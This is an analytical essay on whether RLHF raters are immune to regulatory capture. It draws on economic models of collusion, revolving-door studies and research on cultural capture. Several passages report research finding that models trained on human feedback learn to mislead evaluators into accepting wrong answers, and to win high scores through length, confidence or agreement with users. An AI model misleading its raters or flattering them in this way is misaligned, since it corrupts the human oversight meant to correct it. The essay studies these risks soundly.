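# Do Paid AI Raters Escape Regulatory Capture? Career Incentives and the Judging of AI Outputs

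## What raters do and why they are compared with regulators

AI developers pay people to judge what their models produce. These raters, also called annotators, are mostly contractors. A rater may compare two answers to the same question, score a single answer, correct it, or write the criteria that others will use for scoring. The developer then trains the model to produce more of what raters approve of. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

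Raters do work similar to a regulator's. A bank examiner or a drug reviewer inspects what a firm has done and reports on whether it is good enough, and the report matters a good deal to the firm. Social scientists have long worried that overseers come to serve the firms they oversee, partly because an examiner may hope to work for the bank one day. Most raters have no such hope. This might make their verdicts more trustworthy than a regulator's, but it might also matter little, because a person with nothing to gain can still reach a wrong verdict by believing something false.

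### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how raters would score any output. Finally, the developer uses the predicted scores to adjust the AI model.

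Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting. The model produces two answers. Answer A explains that this depends on the lease and local law, and that ordinary wear usually does not count as damage. Answer B is longer, states flatly that the landlord may keep the money, and cites a statute that covers something else. A rater with a few minutes for the task picks B. Of two colleagues who compare the same answers, one picks A and the other picks B. Majority rule reduces the three opinions to one line of data recording that B beat A.

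The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a number. In the most common set-up, the gap between two such numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Writing r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers:

chance that B wins = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model initially scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, it predicts a 31% chance that B wins. B did win, so training moves the scores closer together, perhaps to 1.1 and 0.5, which raises the predicted chance to 35%. Each comparison has little effect, but over many thousands of them the reward model learns whatever features tend to separate winners from losers. Because the training data contain the raters' choices and not the law, those features may include length, a confident tone and the presence of a citation as well as legal accuracy.

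In the last step, the AI model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No human needs to read these answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the AI model directly from the comparisons, but Coyne points out that this changes almost nothing about the rater's role.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator judges it correct, and what score it earns in training. Training optimizes the score, so it improves correctness only as far as the score tracks human judgment and human judgment tracks the truth. Experts without a time limit could often establish the truth, but they cost too much to use at scale. In the deposit example, human judgment differed from the truth before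 any program was involved.

The gap can also cause harm without a training algorithm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which deals with AI programs as judges, points out that a system also drifts toward what the judge scores highly when a team just writes many versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. Some of what earns a high score is known, including longer answers and agreement with the user.

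Raters come from varied backgrounds. Vendors, the companies that recruit and manage raters and sell their work to developers, still hire generalists but increasingly want doctors, lawyers and other professionals, and this kind of knowledge work gained ground throughout 2026, as Malone reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026). bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that about 30,000 professionals a week work through one vendor, Mercor. It explains that developers pay professionals to describe in detail what a good financial analysis or piece of advertising copy looks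 like because a computer can't test these the way it can test whether code runs. One of these professionals, a former journalist whom the feature calls Katya, joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers and listing the criteria that made them ideal. On a later project, she assessed a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and how well it followed instructions.

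### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The classic source, the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argues that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In one of his examples, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it; later writers attached the phrase. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if the industry, by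 its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own, so benefiting from a rule is not enough.

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the private sector, in either direction. Zinnbauer's *The Vexing Issue of the Revolving Door* places it at the centre of long-running debates about undue influence. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They also warn that a plausible story like this falls far short of proof.

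The evidence for regulatory capture in general is disputed. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom separates a materialist version, in which organised interests with a lot at stake beat the scattered public, from a cultural or cognitive version, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. He finds little solid evidence for the materialist version, since concentrated interests often lose. He thinks the cultural version is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. Any argument that assumes regulators get captured is open to the same doubts.

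### The argument from the missing career

Nobody seems to have published the case for raters' immunity in full. Pieces of it lie scattered through work on capture and on human oversight, and a reconstruction would go like this:

1. Firms capture regulators partly through the prospect of a later job, which works as a payment for leniency, and partly through a professional identity that regulators and industry staff share.
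2. Raters mostly have neither. An AI model cannot hire anyone, few contractors can expect a career at the developer, and most have little contact with its staff.
3. Developers can rotate raters between tasks, screen them against questions whose answers the developer already knows, and replace those who perform badly.
4. Training on human feedback therefore lacks a main channel of regulatory capture.

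The second step has some support in how the work is organised. Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. It is hard to curry favour with an employer whose name one does not know. (Doctors and engineers who rate in their own field may be another matter, at least as regards identity.)

The word "main" in the conclusion needs more defence than it usually gets. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on how AI companies influence American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and 9 the management of information. Media capture and cultural capture through status came next, with 7 each. The revolving door was not among these most common answers. These counts do not measure how strong each channel is, and the experts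 were discussing policymakers. Still, most of the channels they named affect what people know, hear and think important, and a rater's lack of career prospects gives no obvious protection against that.

One reply is that a rater with nothing to gain can still be misled. The closest published version of this point is a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). It holds that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have the power to change something that matters, adequate knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A conflicting interest is one of the paper's examples of how intentions can fail to fit. Having no career at stake therefore helps a rater meet the fourth condition but not the other three. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of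 artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) similarly distinguishes overseers who lack competence from those with harmful incentives. Both works concern the supervision of AI systems generally, but the distinction applies readily to raters.

In an experiment, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. On questions about a long text, a correct verdict earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. After a model was trained on human feedback, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct still rose by about 24 percentage points on those questions and by 18 on programming tasks. Bad incentives cannot explain this rise, because the evaluators had a financial interest in being right. However, they worked under time limits of three and ten minutes, so the result may not generalise to raters with more time.

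In theory, this outcome is not inevitable. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a 2026 paper on comparative feedback, models a human choosing between answers from a better-informed and a worse-informed system, where each system gains when she selects its answer. This gives each system an incentive to tell her what she already believes. But the systems can still report truthfully if she favours the more extreme, and hence less flattering, answer whenever both fit what she knows. This protection comes from how she chooses and does not depend on her career prospects.

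### Who is overseeing whom

The comparison with regulators has so far left unclear which party raters oversee, and most of what follows depends on the answer. There are two candidates, and the argument that raters escape capture because they lack regulators' career incentives is much stronger for one than for the other.

If the AI model is the party being overseen, then the developer is an honest employer that wants accurate reports on the model's work, and the rater is its inspector. Economists already model arrangements like this with three parties, a structure that *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) uses to organise the theoretical literature. At the top is a principal, such as a legislature; in the middle is a supervisor, such as a regulatory agency; and at the bottom is an agent, the firm, which knows things the others do not. Capture in such models typically means that the agent buys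 the supervisor's silence. An AI model cannot buy a rater's silence because it has no money or jobs to offer. On this reading, rotation, screening and replacement are what they appear to be, tools that the developer uses to keep its raters accurate.

On this view the argument is nearly right by definition, so it does not prove much. That leaves epistemic influence, which changes a rater's verdict by changing what the rater believes. It is doubtful whether this counts as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes seriously the possibility that AI systems learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it, and Wen and colleagues describe the misleading behaviour they found as unintended by developers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) stretches the term further,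 applying "regulatory capture" to a case in which nobody receives a job or a bribe. In that case, a learning system comes to dominate a field such as transport or welfare, so that its own sensors become the main way of observing the field and independent agencies lose their authority.

The developer can also be seen as the overseen party, since the ratings help the public, users or a government judge whether its model is safe and useful. The rater then resembles a bank examiner whom the bank already employs, directly or through an agency, rather than one who might join the bank later. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue become less informative, and compares it with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned their fees from the issuers whose debt they graded. That paper is about organisations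 that publish evaluations, and a contractor paid by the hour is in a weaker position than any of them.

The third step of the argument also changes when the developer is the one under scrutiny. Its power to rotate, screen and replace raters, which was a safeguard when it wanted the truth about its model, now lets it choose its own examiners, and it can do so without pressuring anyone. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) analyses an organisation that asks community members to judge an AI assistant's safety and fixes in advance how many people from each demographic group must judge each response. Even if every participant answers truthfully and the group counts are met, whoever assigns the tasks can still steer the program that learns from the judgments by choosing which individuals see which responses.

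Which description fits depends on what the ratings are for, and Coyne distinguishes three models. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and try to answer as they would, and designers who disagree with a rating may overrule it. A rater who defers to the developer is then doing the job, so the idea of capture doesn't apply. Under the evidence model, raters supply independent information, about whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive, and deference destroys the value of that information. Under the authority model, raters act as a kind of small legislature whose decisions bind the developer to some degree.

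Coyne considers the objection that raters cannot hold authority over the designers they answer to, and replies that governments create agencies that supervise them independently. This reply requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer consent to their authority. Neither condition is met when a vendor selects raters for their credentials and a developer tests them against its own preferred answers. Most commercial rating therefore looks like extension or evidence, with the AI model as the party under inspection. The problem arises when a developer presents these ratings to outsiders as independent evidence that its model is safe, because the contractors are then overseeing the company that pays them.

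## How a future job can bend a regulator's judgment, and how often it does

The argument from the missing career assumes that the hope of a future job makes regulators more lenient, and that this effect is large enough to be a main channel of capture. Economists have a good theory of how this works. How often it happens is less clear, and some of the evidence suggests that officials who hope to work for a private employer do their public job better.

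### Paying for silence

The three-party model of principal, supervisor and agent goes back to Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986). In its running example, the principal is a factory owner, the agent is a worker, and the supervisor is an engineer who samples the worker's pieces, counts the faulty ones and tells the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the three, it is easy to get an honest report. The owner pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie about the count.

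If the worker can secretly give the engineer something, the two can agree on whatever report makes the owner pay most, and share the proceeds. In the extreme case where the owner observes only that the pieces have arrived, the report becomes worthless and the owner would do better without an engineer. Tirole expected most of these hidden transfers to be something other than money, because money leaves proof. For example, workers can do their foreman a favour by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors can hire civil servants they have dealt with, and can always justify the hire by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the civil servant is very talented.

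Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to regulation. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and a monopoly is the agent. The firm's technology gives it either low or high costs, and only the firm knows for certain which. If Congress learns that the costs are low, it pays the firm no more than it needs to. If Congress does not know, it has to offer terms on which a high-cost firm could survive, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's costs and can prove them. A low-cost firm will therefore pay the agency to stay silent, up to the extra money it would lose if Congress found out.

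Some of any payment gets lost on the way. In Laffont and Tirole's model a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1, because bribes risk prosecution, because officials would rather have the cash than the dinners, and because some of them dislike acting against the public. In simplified form, collusion pays when

k × G > b

where G is what the agent gains from a lenient report, k is the share of each unit offered that reaches the supervisor, and b is the reward that the supervisor gets for reporting honestly.

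Suppose a lenient report is worth $100,000 to the firm and k is 0.3. The firm can then offer the supervisor at most $30,000 in real benefit. If honesty earns the supervisor a $20,000 bonus, a deal is possible. A job worth $25,000 to the supervisor costs the firm about $83,000, so both gain. A bonus of $30,000 or more prevents any deal. Reducing the firm's gain from a lenient report to $50,000 lowers the bonus needed to $15,000. Laffont and Tirole's central result is that a sensible Congress will reduce this gain to some extent by rewarding the firm less for cutting its costs. The firm then makes less effort, and its customers can end up paying higher prices.

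If k is 0, the lenient report is still worth $100,000, but nothing the firm offers reaches the supervisor, so the value of the offer to the supervisor can never exceed b. Congress can then learn everything the agency knows by paying a flat wage, with no bonus. Laffont and Tirole start from this benchmark case. The argument that raters are safe has the same form, with the AI model in place of the firm.

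All of this makes the agency's report honest, but an honest report can still be wrong or empty. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency sometimes finds nothing and can only report that. Suppose there are 1,000 low-cost firms and the agency uncovers the truth about 60% of them. With k at 0, it honestly exposes 600 firms and has nothing to report on the other 400. Each of those 400 keeps its $100,000, so together they collect $40 million without paying anyone.

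In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency may fail to learn the truth, but it never learns anything false, because its evidence is hard proof and the firm can't tamper with what it sees. Raters, however, can be misled. On the long-text questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, k was 0 and b was $1.50 a question, and evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after an AI model had trained on human feedback, even though, as far as anyone can tell, they reported what they believed.

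A principal that doesn't fear collusion will also rely more on the agency's report. In this model, Congress weakens the firm's incentives more than usual only because the firm might collude with the agency. When k is 0, Congress can drop that precaution. This makes sense if dishonesty is the only danger, but less sense if the firm can fool the agency.

### Why a job can work where a bribe fails

Both models assume that the two sides keep their bargain. But no court will enforce a corrupt promise, and a firm that already has its lenient report saves money by breaking its promise. A regulator who expects this will refuse the bargain.

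*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) models this difficulty. In each period, a firm seeks permission to make a new product, and a different expert at the agency checks whether the product is dangerous. An expert who finds evidence of danger can sometimes hide it. The expert then leaves the agency, and the firm faces the next one. The firm's only reason to reward a lenient expert is to influence later experts.

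A job has that effect because everyone can see it. Later experts notice that the firm looked after their lenient predecessor, and they expect the same. A bribe has to stay secret, so later experts cannot tell whether the firm paid it. A firm that cheats on a promised bribe loses nothing by cheating. It will therefore cheat, and no expert will believe the promise in the first place. Paying in advance does not help, since an expert who has already pocketed the money has no further reason to hide anything. De Chiara and Schwarz prove that in their basic model an unspoken promise of a bribe can never sustain itself. (It might if experts could tell each other who received what, though experts who could commit to such messages might use them to blackmail the firm.)

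The prospect of a future job can also influence experts without anyone discussing it, because they can see what happened to their predecessors. That leaves nothing for a whistleblower to report or an investigator to find.

A firm's promise of a future job is credible only if the firm cares enough about future profit. In De Chiara and Schwarz's illustrative example, permission is worth 20 to the firm, half of all products are dangerous, an expert can hide the evidence in one dangerous case out of five, and hiding it costs the expert 0.5. The promise then becomes credible once the firm values a unit of next period's profit at more than about 0.23 of a unit today. Most firms that expect to be around next year would meet that threshold. A firm that deals with the agency once, or very rarely, would not, and in that case De Chiara and Schwarz see no reason to close the revolving door.

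Where capture is a threat, *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* often favours a conditional ban, under which experts may join the industry afterwards only if they reported a danger. The firm can then hire only experts whose reports went against it. The 2023 version adds that the United States already applies some conditional rules to procurement officials.

### Patent examiners and credit analysts

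Testing this requires records that link officials' individual decisions to their later employers, and the US Patent and Trademark Office has them. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start at as much as $160,000. Examiners have wide discretion because their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. The cover sheet on each letter from the office names both the law firm and the examiner, so each side knows who the other is.

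Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, which they revised in 2024, studied 1.02 million applications that the office decided between 2001 and 2015. Their model of an examiner's decision is short enough to put in words:

generosity to a firm = θ × (wish to work there) + (what the examiner believes the firm deserves)

Capture, in their sense, means that θ is above zero. The equation separates reward from belief, and the same distinction matters for raters. Removing the wish to work somewhere eliminates the reward term but leaves the belief term unchanged.

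Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate compares how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusts for some firms doing better with every examiner. The patent office assigns applications within each technical specialism roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Other firms in the future employer's postal district, where the examiner might also have looked for work, had a smaller advantage of about 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. Examination normally adds about 65 words of restriction to a patent's broadest claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer for future employers. Later patents cited future employers' patents 21% to 27% less often, which is a common but rough sign of lower quality.

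Tabakovic and Wollmann give two good reasons to doubt the innocent explanation that an examiner admires a firm's work, approves more of it and then goes to work there. First, the advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth, when law firms hired three times as many examiners as in years of little or no growth, but only 7.4 points in weak years. It is hard to see why admiration for a firm would fall by half when hiring slows. Second, examiners tend to take jobs near where they studied, a place they chose before they examined any patents. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the office did not.

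The leniency shrinks in bad years but doesn't disappear. Examiners may be planning ahead or hoping to be hired anyway, but some of the remaining 7.4 points could reflect admiration or a shared professional outlook. The study can't separate these explanations, and it finds no secret deals. Tabakovic and Wollmann think no deal is needed, because people avoid annoying someone from whom they will soon want a favour.

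Examiners who later joined law firms decided 7% of the applications, and only some of those applications came from their future employers or nearby firms. The effect is large, but the hope of a job could have bent roughly 7% of the office's decisions at most.

Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, offer a private-sector parallel because some of them later join a company they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings over time with other agencies' ratings, so that real changes in a company's health would cancel out. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judging by the market's view of the same companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth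 of a standard deviation and call it modest.

*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) reviews more findings of this kind. The most telling is that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, brought more enforcement actions after stricter limits on their later employment came into force (Kalmenovitz and colleagues, 2022). Presumably, the prospect of those jobs had been making them more lenient. Tenekedjieva (2020) found that insurance commissioners who later moved into the private sector had been more lenient than others. Katic and Kim (2024) found that firms got regulatory approval faster in the period before they appointed former officers of the US Department of Agriculture.

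### When the prospect of a job makes officials stricter

*The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) points out that theory does not settle whether the hope of a job at a bank makes analysts lenient. They have reason to be lenient if banks hire them in return for favours, but reason to be accurate if banks hire them for their ability. The former congressman Barney Frank, whom it quotes, thought the matter obvious. He told the Wall Street Journal that it "goes against what we know about human nature" to expect people to criticise a firm they hope will hire them.

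*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) presents a simple version of this more hopeful mechanism, taken from Bengt Holmström. An official's results are the sum of talent and effort. Nobody knows how much talent the official has, so employers guess it from current results and set future pay accordingly. The official therefore works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and adjust their guess, so the official fools no one, but would look worse than average by slacking off. Tirole writes that this works only if future employers see the results, the results reveal an ability that matters in the next job, the official cares about the future, and making a good impression is not too hard.

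Tirole also warns that officials concentrate on whatever potential employers notice. A government lawyer whose future employers count successful cases has little reason to worry about whether they were the right cases to bring.

Credit analysts again provide the best test. In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) followed the careers of Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt, which is bundles of loans that investment banks package and sell. The banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Kempf then used two separate sources of variation in an analyst's chance of getting such a job, and in both cases accuracy improved as the chance rose. Among patent examiners, by contrast, better job prospects had led to more leniency towards future employers.

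An earlier version of the paper, Kempf (2015), found that among 229 analysts between 2000 and 2010, those who eventually moved to investment banks were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. But they were no more accurate than other analysts on the small fraction of securities that came from their future employer, as one would expect. ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and capture, adds that their performance on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's.

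SEC lawyers show a similar but weaker pattern. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied civil cases against companies accused of misstating their accounts. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary of the study, lawyers who later joined law firms had enforced somewhat more aggressively, for instance by collecting higher damages or seeking criminal proceedings. The association was weak. It was strongest for lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC defence, and it was reversed for those who stayed in Washington. One plausible explanation for the general pattern is that firms defending companies against the SEC want lawyers who know how to win such cases, and lawyers can prove this only by winning them.

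Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators leave for the private sector in periods when enforcement is intense. This counts against the view that banks mainly reward leniency, but it is weaker evidence than Kempf's because it compares whole periods. A regulator could be tough on banks in general but lenient with one of them, and this would not show up in the totals. Tabakovic and Wollmann make a similar point when they contrast their data on individual examiners and firms with earlier research that compared states or years.

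Barbosa and Straub (2017) studied purchases in Brazil's public health system, including the behavior of individual officials. De Chiara and Schwarz report its main result: civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. But when the administration hired people from a supplier, it bought more from that supplier, and at higher prices.

Duchin and Wang's study is among the most recent and covers the most agencies. They traced the careers of the people who led 50 American federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before, and 64% moved to it afterwards. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector experience, and the sums involved were 486% higher. These heads also issued more new rules and were more likely to oversee complicated ones.

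Duchin and Wang conclude that their results fit competence better than capture. They also allow for a less flattering possibility, that regulators build up expertise in complicated rules because firms will later pay for it. Both readings need some caution. The comparison turns on where agency heads had worked before, so it bears only indirectly on what a future job does to them. Controls for agency and year help, but a president who wants an active agency may simply choose a different sort of person to lead it. (Duchin and Wang also describe their sample as roughly 500 regulators in one place and 1,338 in another.)

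### A narrow channel

These results conflict less than they appear to. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents from examiners who later left for law firms drew about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, and only those granted to future and prospective employers drew fewer. Kempf's analysts were also better than their peers except where their next employer had an interest. It seems people with good outside prospects can be better than average at their job and still favour one firm. Averaging over all their decisions will show the competence, but detecting the favouritism requires looking separately at decisions that involve a likely future employer.

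Laffont and Tirole would object to reading too much into modest effects. In their view, observed collusion is only a small part of the problem, and the larger part is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. If an agency takes decisions away from its staff because it fears favouritism, researchers will find little favouritism there, but the agency will be more rigid. This is a fair point, but it is hard to test, and a defender of almost any theory of hidden influence could make it.

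On the present evidence, the prospect of a future job is a channel of capture, but it mostly affects decisions about identifiable future employers. The argument that raters are immune seems to overstate its importance by calling it the main channel. Officials can also favor a firm without hoping for anything in return, because they share its outlook or have only its information, and none of these studies measures that. Lacking career prospects can also remove an incentive to be accurate. Kempf's analysts became more accurate when a bank might hire them, but this incentive depends on banks being able to see how accurate they were, and few raters can expect a future employer to check whether they were right about, for example, a tenant's deposit.

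### What the channel needs

The prospect of a future job can make a regulator lenient only if four conditions hold. Discretion is the only one that someone rating an AI model clearly meets.

1. The agent must be able to pay. A law firm has salaries to offer. In a rating task an AI model can put text on a screen and nothing else. The text may please the rater, and Tirole does count affection and respect among the hidden payments in a workplace. But the rater reads a flattering answer before giving a verdict, and keeps the pleasure of it whatever the verdict is. In this it resembles the bribe in advance in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, which gave the expert no reason to hide anything. Flattery gives a rater no reason to report what he or she doesn't believe. It may well change the belief.

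2. The agent must recognise who helped. Patent examiners put their names to their decisions. Training on pooled ratings, by contrast, gives the AI model no sign of which rater was kind to it. Tirole noticed the same advantage in the anonymous reviewing of journal articles, where author and referee have in effect a single encounter and no way to trade favours over time. The anonymity runs in one direction only, however, since a vendor that pays raters and checks their work has to know whose verdict is whose.

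3. The supervisor must have discretion. Tirole traces capture to officials who know more than the people they report to and can therefore shade a report without anyone noticing. He sees rule books as the standard remedy, at the price of ignoring what the official knows. Raters do have discretion. Detailed scoring criteria narrow it, as do test questions with known answers, but choosing between two plausible explanations of tenancy law remains a judgment that nobody else may ever look at. An unexamined verdict can be a mistake as easily as a favour, so this condition matters even when the other three fail.

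4. The supervisor must expect a reward. Patent examiners were less than half as generous to their future employers in years when jobs were scarce, and De Chiara and Schwarz's experts cooperate only because they have seen the firm look after others. No rater has watched an AI model reward a colleague, and the version under review today may be gone after the next round of training. Any expectation a rater has will attach to the developer or the vendor, who decide whether there is more work next week.

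## Shared professional identity among regulators and among raters

An official who would never work for a bank may still come to see the world as bankers do, which social scientists call cultural capture. It needs no payment or promise, so removing the career incentive does not prevent it, and raters would have to escape it for some other reason. One proposed reason is that they do not share a professional identity with the people who build AI. That seems largely true, but it protects raters less than one might expect.

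### How regulators come to think like bankers

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain why American agencies mostly gave the financial industry what it wanted in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. One of his cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, Citibank's main regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

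It is hard to show that the regulator knowingly acted against the public, because a reasonable person could believe that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak asks why, when both sides had reasonable arguments, officials so often found the industry's more convincing.

He answers that people judge an argument partly by who makes it. Officials more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Each of these influences can work alone, but they often coincide. A bank's lawyer may have attended the same law school as the official she meets with, earn several times as much, and send her children to the same school as his.

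Group identity has the most experimental support. People sorted into groups at random, or by a trivial feature, give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. In Kwak's example from bank regulation, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's regulator.

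Status can sway people even when they have no good reason to defer. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people with a "star", which the researchers had handed out more or less at random. Kwak sees something similar in the decision to let banks use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory that famous economists supported. Such support can be a fair sign that a theory is right, but agreeing with the new theory also made a regulator feel sophisticated.

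Social relationships influence regulators through ordinary politeness and sympathy. The US Treasury used to invite bloggers to briefings with senior officials. After attending one, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to the officials, though the only material benefit was cookies. "I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. Financial firms have far more chances to build sympathy among regulators than their critics do. In early 2011, the chairman of the agency that regulates derivatives said that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

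Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's staff and mix with them socially, where the industry has prestige or a purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are technical. He also expects firms to rely on it more when bribes and similar favours become difficult. If he is right, a developer or an AI model that cannot offer raters a career would have to rely on cultural capture instead. This kind of capture may also be harder to undo, because an official who has absorbed an idea for its prestige may not know where the belief came from, whereas one who sides with a firm for gain would accept a better offer from its opponents.

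Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to show that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several possible reasons for a belief. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, makes the same concession but describes what he considers an unusually clear case. When the Securities and Exchange Commission was deciding whom to charge over a Goldman Sachs mortgage deal, the head of the investigating team wrote an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". A colleague, James Kidney, had warned the team not to adopt the thinking of the "Wall Street Elders". Even in this case, Kwak says he cannot judge whether the agency could have won the broader case that Kidney wanted to bring.

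Heims (2023), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, traced regulators' decisions about the drug Vioxx. She found elements of cultural capture, the revolving door and information overload, but none strong enough to explain why regulators approved the drug and did not restrict it more.

Researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure when they study cultural capture. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) defines it as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the regulated and marginalise other views. The paper reviews 39 studies, finds seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, and reduces these to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Chesterfield and colleagues believe that cultural capture is usually a greater threat than bribery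 in established democracies. But they also propose 33 new behavioural indicators for testing their concepts, and because so many new measures are needed, researchers can't yet say much about how large the effect is.

### What Dutch supervisors reveal about identity

The most direct test comes from the Netherlands. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed staff at the Dutch central bank, which checks whether banks, insurers and pension funds are financially sound, and at the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, which checks how financial firms behave. The analysis covers 254 supervisors, who had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial industry before joining.

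The survey measured identification with the financial sector through six statements, which supervisors rated from 1 to 7. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another concerned whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector. Four more statements measured identification with their own profession, including one about whether being a supervisor was an important part of who they were. The supervisors also answered questions about their job performance from their boss's point of view, which Veltrop and de Haan hoped would make the answers less self-serving.

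Supervisors with longer careers in the industry identified with it more, and those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower (standardised coefficient −0.17). One extra point on the seven-point identification scale went with a performance score about 0.12 points lower, also on a seven-point scale.

This effect is small and appears only after statistical adjustment. The simple correlation between identifying with the industry and performance was −0.05, and with a sample of this size the true correlation could easily be zero. Supervisors who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their own profession, which was associated with better performance. Unless the analysis separates the two, the positive effect of professional identity largely masks the negative effect of industry identity.

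The professional identity did more than improve performance in general. It also weakened the link between identifying with the industry and doing the job badly. In the fullest version of the analysis:

effect of industry identification on performance = −0.20 + 0.17 × (strength of professional identity)

Here 0 stands for an average professional identity and 1 for one standard deviation above average. The effect is −0.37, nearly twice its usual size, for a supervisor one standard deviation below average, and −0.03, practically nothing, for a supervisor one standard deviation above. Supervisors could apparently feel like part of the financial world and still do the job well if being a supervisor mattered enough to them.

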